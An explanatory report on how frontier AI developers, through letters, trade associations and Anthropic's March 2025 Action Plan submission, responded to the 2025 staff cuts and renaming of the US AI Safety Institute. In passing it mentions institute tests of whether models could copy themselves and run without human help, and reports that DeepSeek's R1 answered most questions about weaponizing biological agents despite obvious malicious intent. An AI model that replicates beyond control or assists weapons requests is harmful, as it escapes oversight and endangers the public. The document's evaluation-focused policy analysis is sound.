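# How frontier AI firms responded to the 2025 cuts and renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

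## What the US AI Safety Institute was and what happened to it in 2025

The US AI Safety Institute was a small government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on making them safer. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In early 2025, under President Trump, the institute lost its director and NIST prepared to dismiss about 500 people. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mandate.

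The institute could do little without the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. It wanted to test their models, but no law required them to provide those models. Judging how the companies responded to the institute's troubles requires knowing what it was and how much of the expected disruption happened.

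### What the institute did

According to Rob Reich's *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), the White House persuaded the chief executives of many leading AI companies in 2023 to voluntarily give access to their newest models for testing before release, and the institute grew out of the need for someone to design and run those tests. Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, was a senior adviser at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute days later at the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

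Elizabeth Kelly, who had helped write the Biden order at the White House, became the institute's first director in February 2024. That July she divided its work into testing, guidance and research in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The staff built tests to run on new models before release. They had just published draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. They also did their own research, because even developers could not explain some of their models' outputs.

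According to Reich, the tests dealt chiefly with national security: whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, whether it could mount cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. The staff did not address the ordinary uses of a chatbot, and Reich recalled that they always took care to say they did not certify models as safe.

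The institute also had no power to compel anyone. Kelly said it was "not a regulatory organization". The only real duty Biden's order placed on developers was to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the results of their safety tests. A different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for that requirement, and the rules for it were still unfinished in July 2024. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that the institute's guidance might still influence firms, because a bank's technology chief could read it and then ask Google or Microsoft whether they followed it. Kelly agreed. This influence was modest and did not grow much. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still found that nobody at the AI firms or in the federal government was legally obliged to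 listen to the institute's successor.

Reich attributed the companies' cooperation to self-interest. A firm that lets the government test its models can say that it is not the only judge of their safety, and if one of those models later causes a disaster, the firm has some protection against the claim that it was careless. Reich was not present when the White House negotiated the original commitments, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, the firms had a selfish reason to want the institute to survive, apart from any public-spirited one.

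On 29 August 2024, the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also had an advisory consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organizations, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta but not Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla, according to Meyer (2025) in the Fortune report *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*.

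### Money, staff and legal footing

The institute had a small budget. In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) put its funding at no more than $10 million for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, less than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had announced for their institutes. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) gives a higher figure of $10 million in each of those years. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the US institute also received a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Allen put the British institute's funding at £50 million a year, or about $65 million.

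Reich recalled the institute's funding as "couch change", meaning whatever the Commerce Department could find in its existing budget. He said that Congress had neither authorized the institute nor funded it. His claim about funding is hard to reconcile with the published figures, though everybody agrees that the budget was small. The staff was small too. Reich was roughly the fifth person to join, and he joked that one of his qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford paid for him.

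The institute's lack of authorization mattered more than its lack of money. Congress had never passed a law giving it a legal basis, so an administration could close it without asking Congress. Members of both parties tried to pass such a law in 2024 but failed.

The institute's staff were also vulnerable because they were new. Federal employees are on probation for the first year or two in a post, which makes them much easier to dismiss. Probation doesn't imply misconduct, as the think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains, and it can also apply to people who have moved between agencies or been promoted. It affects a minority of staff at an older agency, but it affected virtually everyone at the institute, which had done most of its hiring since the spring of 2024. An order to dismiss probationary employees across the government would therefore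 empty the institute, even if the order wasn't aimed at it.

### January and February 2025: departures and a plan for cuts

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. This removed the document the institute was based on but, as Meyer points out, did not abolish the institute. On the same day the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sent a memo asking agencies to list their probationary staff and justify each job.

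By then people were already leaving. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body. Reich left on 17 January. On 30 January Brookings (2025) announced that Elham Tabassi would join it on 10 March. She was NIST's chief AI adviser and the lead author of its widely used framework for managing AI risk. Kelly's last day was 5 February. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was confident the institute's "future is bright". Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) quoted her and noted that nobody knew what the new administration planned for the institute.

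The next sign came when Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February without any of the institute's staff. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration had cancelled their trips along with those of other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, and sent two advisers from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Because the cancellations went beyond the institute, they are weak evidence of hostility towards it. Vance's speech is better evidence, since he told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Within days, the British government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

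On 13 February the personnel office told agencies to start firing probationary workers and to finish by the 17th. The news reached the institute on 19 February. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* described the institute as "gutted" and reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff who ran the CHIPS Act programs, which subsidize US semiconductor manufacturing and research.

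Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. It reported that up to roughly 500 dismissals were being prepared, that some employees had received verbal notice, and that the final scope was undecided. It said institute staff "could also face cuts". Both outlets relied on anonymous sources, and both gave the proportion of staff facing dismissal in the CHIPS offices but no figure for the institute. Much of what people said over the following days about the institute's destruction was based on these two stories.

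Axios (2025) cautioned the next day that it was unclear whether the administration was targeting the institute because it worked on AI safety or because its staff were the easiest to fire. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Musk, made the cuts while going through probationary staff across the government. Musk also owned xAI, one of the frontier developers.

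Advocacy groups objected immediately. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said that the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security. By 20 February, anyone who wanted to defend the institute publicly could see that it was time to do so.

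### March 2025: the dismissals

At the end of February, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that the personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. The ruling did not cover the Commerce Department. NIST still paused the dismissals it had planned for Friday 28 February, then went ahead with 73 of them on Monday 3 March, according to Government Executive's *Some agencies are still firing probationers while others have recalled theirs* (2025). That is about 15 percent of the number in the February reports.

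Most of the 73 worked on semiconductors. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) counted 42 people hired under the CHIPS Act and quoted a dismissed employee as saying that two-thirds of the CHIPS for America staff had gone. Axios (2025) reported the same number and added that "No technical staff were included."

On 13 March a federal court in Maryland temporarily blocked the firings at Commerce and other departments. Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reported that on 17 March the department told its dismissed probationary employees it was reinstating them on paid administrative leave. After an appeals court sided with the administration on 9 April, Commerce restored the original terminations at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, as Douglas and Volcovici reported for Reuters. Their story covered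 only that agency, so it does not show what happened to the people dismissed from NIST.

Twenty-two House Democrats wrote in a letter on 2 April that the Commerce Department was looking to cut as much as 20 percent of its staff, that NIST was planning another round of layoffs, and that a voluntary resignation program was already hurting NIST's work (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues*, 2025).

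### How many institute staff lost their jobs

The 73 people dismissed on 3 March probably included nobody from the institute, though this inference depends on two Axios reports both being right. One said that no technical staff were among the 73. The other, published a few days earlier, said that technical staff might be spared, which would protect the institute because all of its employees had technical expertise.

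This is somewhat uncertain. The institute did not consist only of engineers. In 2024, the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named a leadership team that included a chief vision officer, an acting chief operating officer, a head of international engagement, and Reich, a philosopher who told audiences that he had no technical training. The press accounts also do not say which NIST offices the other 31 dismissed employees came from, so they could have included one or two of the institute's support staff.

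Other accounts also suggest that the institute avoided mass layoffs. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote on 6 March that mass dismissal would have been an "existential threat" to the institute, but that the threat "did not come to fruition". Reich, who still knew people there, said in a talk published on 11 March that Kelly and a few others had left by choice and that he knew of no deliberate cuts. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) said the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, still held that job in July 2026, according to Transformer.

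Newspapers reported a planned mass layoff at the institute, but the government did not carry it out. The institute did lose its director and a handful of staff who chose to leave, and its future became uncertain. Axios reported in late February that staff were still examining frontier models for national security risks, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

In the second half of February, public reports about the institute conflicted. Axios first called it "gutted", Bloomberg said only that its staff could face cuts, and about a week later Axios reported that they might be spared. A firm that kept quiet in March could reasonably say that the worst had not happened. But a firm reading these stories had good reason to think the institute was in danger, though not that it was finished, and a month after the dismissals House Democrats were still warning of further layoffs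 at NIST.

### The split in Congress

Republicans disagreed among themselves about the institute. Its most powerful opponent was Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2024 Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized the institute. Cruz blocked the bill, arguing that the institute was a way for the Biden administration to over-regulate AI. The institute had no power to regulate, so this was an exaggeration unless Cruz meant that voluntary standards tend to become rules. The deeper objection was to the institute's premise. A spokesman told Axios in February 2025 that Cruz supported Trump's refocusing of the government's AI work, and that the committee's Republicans saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'"

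Young, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Jerry Moran of Kansas, by contrast, had privately pushed back against gutting NIST. Axios reported their opposition, citing unnamed sources. A week earlier, the offices of Young and Rounds had declined to comment on the planned firings. Young was waiting for the administration's plans to become clear before reintroducing the authorization bill, and was willing to change the institute's name or rewrite the bill to meet objections. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was considering a bill that would rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Neither bill had been introduced by the end of February.

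The public defense came from Democrats and mostly concerned NIST as a whole. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a co-sponsor of Young's bill, said that weakening the agency would "cede ground to China". Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi, Haley Stevens and Zoe Lofgren argued much the same in a 25 February letter to Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) quotes their letter alongside others from trade associations.

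Lutnick's position was less clear. At his confirmation hearing in January, he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted the country to set AI standards with a light touch, as it had for cybersecurity. His remarks didn't suggest that he was about to shut the institute, and they gave its supporters in industry an argument the administration might accept, that standards help American firms win. Supporters in both parties were already offering to drop the word "safety" if the work could continue.

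### The White House asks for ideas, and the institute gets a new name

Meanwhile, the White House was seeking comments on a planned AI Action Plan. An executive order of 23 January had called for the plan, which would state what the government should do to keep the United States ahead in AI. On 6 February the Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) invited anyone to comment, and the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) gave the deadline as 15 March.

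NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies for the White House, wrote in its summary of the request that the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep needlessly burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Developers would have read this as an invitation to ask for less regulation. The request was also the obvious place to tell the people who would decide, on the record, whether the institute should continue. The comment period opened the day after Kelly left and closed 12 days after the dismissals at NIST, so a company that wrote near the deadline knew about both.

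The administration did not settle the matter until the summer. In late May, Axios learned of a plan to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, a name the administration dropped within the week. One person who had seen an early draft of the press release said the institute's responsibilities would stay largely the same.

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a narrower mandate. The center would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It would stay inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee a week later.

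## The letters industry signed in 2024 and during the threatened layoffs of early 2025

In October 2024, six of the seven frontier developers, all but xAI, signed a letter asking Congress to give the institute a basis in law. A few months later, when hundreds of jobs at NIST were under threat, none of the seven signed the main industry letter defending the agency. Eight trade associations and advocacy groups sent that letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 10 March 2025, and they did not mention the institute in it.

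This may not be the retreat it looks like, because companies often leave such letters to their trade associations, and at least four of the developers belonged to one that signed.

### The 2024 letters to Congress

On 29 July 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, sent a letter to Congress (ARI and ITI, 2024). It urged the leaders of the Senate and House committees responsible for AI bills to authorize the institute. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the letter, along with more than 40 other organizations. Google, Anthropic and xAI did not.

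The signatories argued mostly on commercial grounds. They said that many businesses were putting off using AI, partly because they were unsure of the risks, and that voluntary standards would reassure them. They thought companies outside the technology industry had the most to gain, since those companies could not design their own tests. The signatories compared the institute's work to NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide that some companies had used to win customers' trust, and noted that NIST has no power to regulate. They also wanted a law so that companies would keep their say in how the standards developed. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons, although Reich described national security as the main subject of the institute's tests.

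The letter was timed for a meeting at which the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider a bill authorizing the institute. Gastfriend (2024) announced the letter a few days beforehand in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, said in the announcement that the institute and its consortium were critical to building trust in AI. The committee then quoted the signatories in its own publicity for the bill, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

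On 21 October 2024, a larger group of 66 organizations, headed by ITI and ARI, wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers. One signatory, the Software & Information Industry Association, published the letter (SIIA, 2024). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed again, joined by Google, Anthropic, chipmakers such as Intel and AMD, and the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. xAI again did not sign.

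This time the signatories asked for something more specific. They wanted Congress to pass a law before its term ended in early January, and they named two bills that committees had already approved:

- the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican
- the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat

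The signatories urged the House and Senate to agree on a final text that would authorize and fund the institute. They described its job as research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of AI systems. The developers who signed were asking the government to keep testing their own products.

Ted Cruz blocked the Senate bill, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In February Obernolte said he would reintroduce his House bill, which Axios described as the bill to rename the institute. So before Trump won the election, the developers who signed the October 2024 letter had backed a bill associated with dropping "safety" from the institute's name, although their letter used the existing name throughout.

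The companies risked little by signing in 2024. Both bills had sponsors from both parties, the institute could not compel the companies to do anything, and the sitting administration had created it. The October letter is good evidence that the six developers wanted the institute to continue under those conditions, but weaker evidence that they would defend it against a president who did not want it.

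### The letter of 10 March 2025

The administration was still deciding how much to cut when the eight groups wrote to Lutnick. Agencies had until the end of that week to send the White House their plans for further layoffs, and NIST had dismissed 73 people a week before the letter, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback*.

SIIA's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) gives the text and the full list of signatories. Besides SIIA, the signatories were TechNet, a lobbying group of technology executives; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA); the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), which represents web hosts and data centers; Engine, which lobbies for startups; the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF); ARI; and the Center for AI Policy.

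The groups built their argument around Trump, writing that NIST's AI work had begun in his first term, when a 2019 executive order required the agency to plan the government's part in setting technical standards. They praised NIST's framework for managing AI risk as part of a "light-touch, non-regulatory approach", close to what Lutnick had called for at his confirmation hearing. Other countries were spending more on AI and trying to shape international standards, and the groups warned that shrinking NIST or "eliminating these initiatives" would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead.

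They also accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" and recommended "a reshaped approach" that would direct NIST's expertise towards security and economic goals. They did not object to the administration changing NIST's work, provided it kept the people who could do that work.

The March letter does not contain the institute's name or the words "safety", "testing" or "evaluation". Five of the eight groups (SIIA, TechNet, ARI, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for Data Innovation) had signed the October letter, in which they asked Congress to fund an institute that tested AI systems before release. In March they asked Lutnick to support standards, voluntary frameworks and measurement science.

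Under this wording, Lutnick could have satisfied the groups and still closed the institute, as long as other parts of NIST continued to write AI standards. The text also fits a more generous reading, that the institute was one of "these initiatives" because it did much of NIST's newer AI work, and that Lutnick would have understood this. The groups defended NIST, which housed the institute, but made no request that specifically protected the institute.

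The omission was probably deliberate, because several of the signatories had recently supported the institute by name. In 2024 Paul Lekas, a senior vice president at SIIA, had said it would be the "cornerstone for advancing the science of AI safety" in the United States. On 19 February 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, had condemned the cuts within hours of the first reports in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). Only four days earlier, ARI had organized another letter that described the institute and its purpose.

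The most likely explanation is that NIST was easier to defend. Lutnick had praised its scientists, while Vance and the Republicans on Cruz's committee had dismissed worries about AI safety. Groups that wanted to save the institute's staff could reasonably have decided to talk about NIST and leave out the word "safety". i2Coalition said the letter was meant to get the administration to "preserve and strengthen" NIST's work on AI standards and voluntary frameworks. That fits this explanation, but a group that cared about standards and was indifferent to the institute could have said the same.

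The groups had told Lutnick that they would accept some change, so he did not defy the industry's stated wishes when he renamed the institute and narrowed its mandate three months later.

### The startups that named the institute

ARI's other letter shows that it was possible to mention the institute to the Trump administration. The AI Innovators Alliance (2025), a coalition ARI had put together, sent it on 6 March 2025 to Lutnick and to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The 21 signatories were mostly founders and executives of small companies, along with ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, and none came from a frontier developer.

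The signatories argued that the government needed a science of measuring AI to know what the most advanced models could do and where people could safely use them, and that the institute's role was to provide that knowledge. Britain, Canada and members of the European Union had set up their own institutes, and the signatories warned that if the United States did not lead in standards, the EU or China would write rules that became the world's default. They added that without clear American standards, investors would hesitate and startups would find it harder to fit their products into the market.

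Even this letter was gentle. The signatories did not mention the dismissals at NIST three days before, and came closest in asking the administration to attract and preserve technical talent in government. They gave as much space to the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and small companies access to computing power and data. ARI's publicity was blunter. MacKenzie named the institute in the headline, *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, and quoted Gastfriend as saying that programs like it were "squarely on the pro-innovation side".

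Two of the companies represented, Leela AI and Trustible, had also signed both 2024 letters, so their executives were willing to name the institute under either administration. Small companies have much less to lose than Google or OpenAI from annoying the White House, but they also have much less influence. Lutnick could not tell from this letter whether the companies whose models the institute tested still wanted it to exist.

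### Which developers belonged to the associations

Several frontier developers were connected to the 10 March letter through the groups that signed it, most clearly through TechNet. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as joining before Cohere, another AI company, and Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) dates Cohere's arrival to 1 October 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore members by that autumn and very probably still were in March. When OpenAI joined, TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said that its membership would strengthen the group's work with lawmakers on AI regulation. In about April 2025, TechNet's executive council included Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and David Zapolsky, who held a similar post at Amazon.

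Google and Amazon also had connections to most of the other signatories. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists SIIA, CCIA, TechNet, Engine, i2Coalition and ITIF among the groups that received its most substantial contributions. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) records payments of at least $10,000 to SIIA, CCIA, Engine, i2Coalition and ITIF. Both documents cover the whole year. Either company could therefore have joined one of these groups after March, but it is unlikely that either joined all of them that late.

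The evidence for Meta is weaker. It was a sponsor of ITIF in July 2025, according to *Trump Handouts to Big Tech* (2025) by Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. The group's earlier file, *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), lists Meta as a member of TechNet but relies on a membership list from January 2022. There is no clear sign of a connection in either direction for Microsoft or xAI.

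| Developer | July 2024 letter | October 2024 letter | 10 March 2025 letter | Known connections to the March signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | SIIA, CCIA, TechNet, Engine, i2Coalition, ITIF |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | TechNet |
| Google | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | SIIA, CCIA, TechNet, Engine, i2Coalition, ITIF |
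| Meta | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | ITIF (sponsor); TechNet in 2022 |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Not established |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | TechNet |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not established |

ITI, which led both 2024 letters, and BSA, a business software association that signed them, are missing from the March letter. Both had frontier developers as members. Google and Amazon paid ITI in 2025, and Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships* lists ITI among the associations that received between $100,000 and $499,000 from the company in fiscal 2024. OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024, when Microsoft was already a member (Chon, 2024, *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member*).

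ITI's absence is the more surprising of the two, because it wrote to Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, about NIST around the same time. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, ITI joined seven other groups, none of them a frontier developer, in a letter urging the government to keep funding NIST's cybersecurity work. The groups praised NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its center for joint projects with industry, and mentioned AI only as one of several research areas, alongside secure communications and new forms of encryption. It is not known why ITI signed this letter but not the one on AI. It may have preferred the safer subject, or it may have been dividing the work with SIIA.

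### What the companies told reporters

There is also no sign that any of the developers defended the institute in the press, which they could have done without signing anything. In the days after the first layoff reports, Axios quoted Brad Carson, ARI's president, and Jim Secreto, a former aide to Biden's commerce secretary, who said that cutting the AI safety staff "would be a mistake". It also quoted an unnamed former Commerce official, who warned that the government would lose sight of what the most powerful models could do. Meyer relied on Carson and two other heads of advocacy groups. The Hill previewed its report with a quotation from Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who compared the administration's promise of AI leadership to a Trojan horse with cuts to federal research inside.

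None of these pieces includes a comment from a frontier developer, or a refusal to give one. The same reporters did note when others stayed silent. Axios listed four senators whose offices declined to comment, and Meyer recorded that NIST and the Commerce Department had not replied. If OpenAI or Google had turned down a request, the reporters would probably have noted that too. The reporters may never have asked, in which case the companies simply did not volunteer an opinion.

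Coverage of the March letter followed the same pattern. Axios wrote that the tech industry was "throwing its weight" behind government science, and FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball* described the signatories as leading tech associations. Both articles quoted the letter at length without quoting a developer. The letter came from five industry groups, two advocacy groups and a think tank's research center, but a reader could easily have concluded that the big AI companies had spoken up for NIST.

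Anthropic and OpenAI did discuss the institute in their Action Plan submissions to the White House in March. Axios had reported in late February that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments, and nobody seems to have reported a withdrawal in March. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their testing agreements voluntarily, so either could easily have dropped its agreement to please the new administration. Staying was a mild form of support, but it also took the least effort, because leaving would have attracted attention and the agreements required little of the companies while the institute's future was unclear.

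### How much the missing signatures mean

A missing signature on a single letter is poor evidence of a company's views. Google and Anthropic did not sign the July 2024 letter, but their actions over the next few months showed they were not opposed. Anthropic signed a testing agreement with the institute on 29 August, and both companies signed the October letter. They may have missed the July letter for an ordinary reason, such as a slow approval process.

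No individual company signed the March letter, not even IBM, Cisco, Intel or Salesforce, which had all signed in October. SIIA may have invited only associations and nonprofits, a normal way to put a letter together quickly. If so, we can infer almost nothing about the frontier developers from their absence.

The developers' membership in these associations does not show that they supported the letter. A trade association speaks for its members collectively, and a member may disagree with it or never have read the draft. Amazon states that it may not agree with every position of the groups it pays. Google's list includes both the American Civil Liberties Union and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, and Google is unlikely to agree with both on everything. Both companies also fund the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose chief executive in February criticized the plan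 to cut the institute. That criticism does not count as a statement by Google or Amazon. The March letter deserves only a little more weight as evidence of their views, because TechNet exists to lobby for its members and senior executives from both companies sat on its council.

The October 2024 letter is the best reason to treat the developers' silence in March 2025 as significant. Six developers signed it even though SIIA, TechNet, ITI and BSA also signed, so they evidently thought a company's signature added something to its association's. The institute was in far more danger in March 2025, but none of the six wrote a letter of their own, which they could have done even if SIIA's letter was open only to associations.

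Speaking out had become riskier. In October the companies were asking Congress to pass popular bills, but in March they would have been publicly criticizing a new administration that was about to write its AI policy and whose cost-cutting team was led by the owner of a competitor. A company that still valued the institute had good reasons to let its trade association speak for it, and to let the association talk about NIST. Because a company that no longer cared would have done the same, the letters alone don't show whether the companies still valued the institute.

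xAI's position had not changed. It signed neither of the 2024 letters and had stayed out of the institute's consortium, so it had no public support to withdraw. The other six developers had publicly supported the institute in 2024. None of them signed the March letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI still wrote to the White House about the institute that month.

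## Anthropic's request that the institute be preserved

On 6 March 2025, three days after NIST dismissed 73 people, Anthropic asked the White House to "Preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce". The request was in its Action Plan submission, a ten-page letter to the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anthropic made it as part of an argument about national security and did not mention that the institute was in danger. The eight groups that wrote to Lutnick four days later did not ask for the institute to be preserved.

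### The argument for government testing

Anthropic (2025) expected "powerful AI" to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It meant systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on a task alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. It predicted dramatic advances over the next two to four years in areas that matter to security, particularly biological weapons and cyberattacks. It therefore argued that the government needed to be able to quickly assess any powerful model, American or foreign, for threats and for uses its own agencies might want.

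Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. But officials could not make that decision until they could produce and weigh the evidence themselves. So in March 2025 Anthropic wanted the government to have the people and equipment it would need to decide whether testing should be mandatory, but was not asking for mandatory testing.

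An administration that disliked regulation could accept Anthropic's request, because keeping the institute would not commit it to any new rules. A critic such as Cruz could reply that the institute would probably find reasons to regulate, because its job is to look for them.

Anthropic's evidence came from two models. The first, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic found this in its own tests and said that voluntary exercises with the US and UK institutes had confirmed it.

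In the letter, Anthropic did not say which tasks the model had become better at, or how much closer it could bring someone to a working weapon. It cited the model's system card, the technical report published with a new model, for the results. It cited its June 2024 announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the two institutes' role. That announcement came two months before Anthropic signed its testing agreement with the US institute, so it cannot document a test of the newer model. The citation may have been a mistake, but it came in the passage where the institute's work mattered most to the argument.

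The second model was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had put online for anyone to download. Anthropic did not think R1 had dangerous capabilities, but in early tests it found that R1 answered most questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. These tests measured R1's willingness to help, not its ability, and a willing model that knows little about weapons is not very dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a sign that later models would know more, and R1 was a sign that some developers would release them without effective safeguards.

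R1 also showed the limits of voluntary agreements. DeepSeek had not agreed to give the institute early access, so the government could examine its models quickly only if it already had testers in place. Anthropic could test R1 itself, but it had a commercial interest in finding that a Chinese competitor was unsafe. This conflict of interest is another reason to want an official tester, though Anthropic did not cite it.

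### The four requests

Anthropic's request to preserve the institute was the first of four. The company wanted the administration to build on the institute's agreements with AI companies, including Anthropic, to improve outside testing for national security risks.

Anthropic also asked the White House to direct NIST to develop a full set of national security tests and a protocol for applying them systematically. NIST would consult the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and partner with frontier developers. Anthropic also requested access to classified computing, both in the cloud and on government premises, which testers need to check a model's answers against secret information about weapons. Finally, it asked for a team of people with expertise in both national security and AI.

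This amounted to a larger version of what the institute already did, but only the first request depended on the institute's survival. Anthropic wanted the new team to be "within the federal government", so the administration could have put it in an intelligence agency. Elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic proposed a lot of new work for NIST, which was losing staff. It wanted the agency to write security standards for the data centers that train and run AI models, and technical standards for keeping models encrypted while in use.

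Anthropic asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security to enforce controls on chip exports, but not for the institute. In the October 2024 letter, it had urged Congress to authorize the institute, but it did not ask the White House to support authorization.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic's submission did not mention that the institute's director had left or that NIST had just dismissed staff. The word "preserve" was the only hint. Anthropic also did not criticize the administration. It adopted the White House's language about American "dominance", praised Trump's energy policy and credited his first term with the original restrictions on semiconductor exports to rivals. It recommended using a Biden-era national security memorandum on AI from October 2024, but did not name Biden.

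Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar approach in October 2025, in which the company says when it agrees with a policy and proposes an alternative when it doesn't.

Anthropic argued for preserving the institute entirely on national security grounds. It did not use the commercial arguments of the July 2024 letter to Congress, or the argument about American firms setting the world's standards. The focus on national security matched the tests that the institute ran. It was probably also tactical, because the administration would find a warning about Chinese models and biological weapons harder to dismiss than a general appeal to safety. But the argument fitted a narrower institute equally well, and that is what Lutnick created in June.

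Anthropic did little to publicize the request. The summary on its website listed national security testing first among six areas but did not name the institute. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025), the news site Semafor's same-day article on the proposal, did not name the institute either. Anthropic made its support public in the full letter, but it was addressing the officials who would write the Action Plan and did not try to rally anyone else.

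### The response to the Action Plan in July

The White House's Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the renamed center, CAISI, a role in evaluating frontier models. The same day, Anthropic said it was glad that the plan affirmed the center's work, looked forward to continuing their "close partnership" and encouraged the administration "to continue to invest in CAISI". It credited the center with a leading role in developing tests for biological risks, and advised concentrating on the most acute threats to national security.

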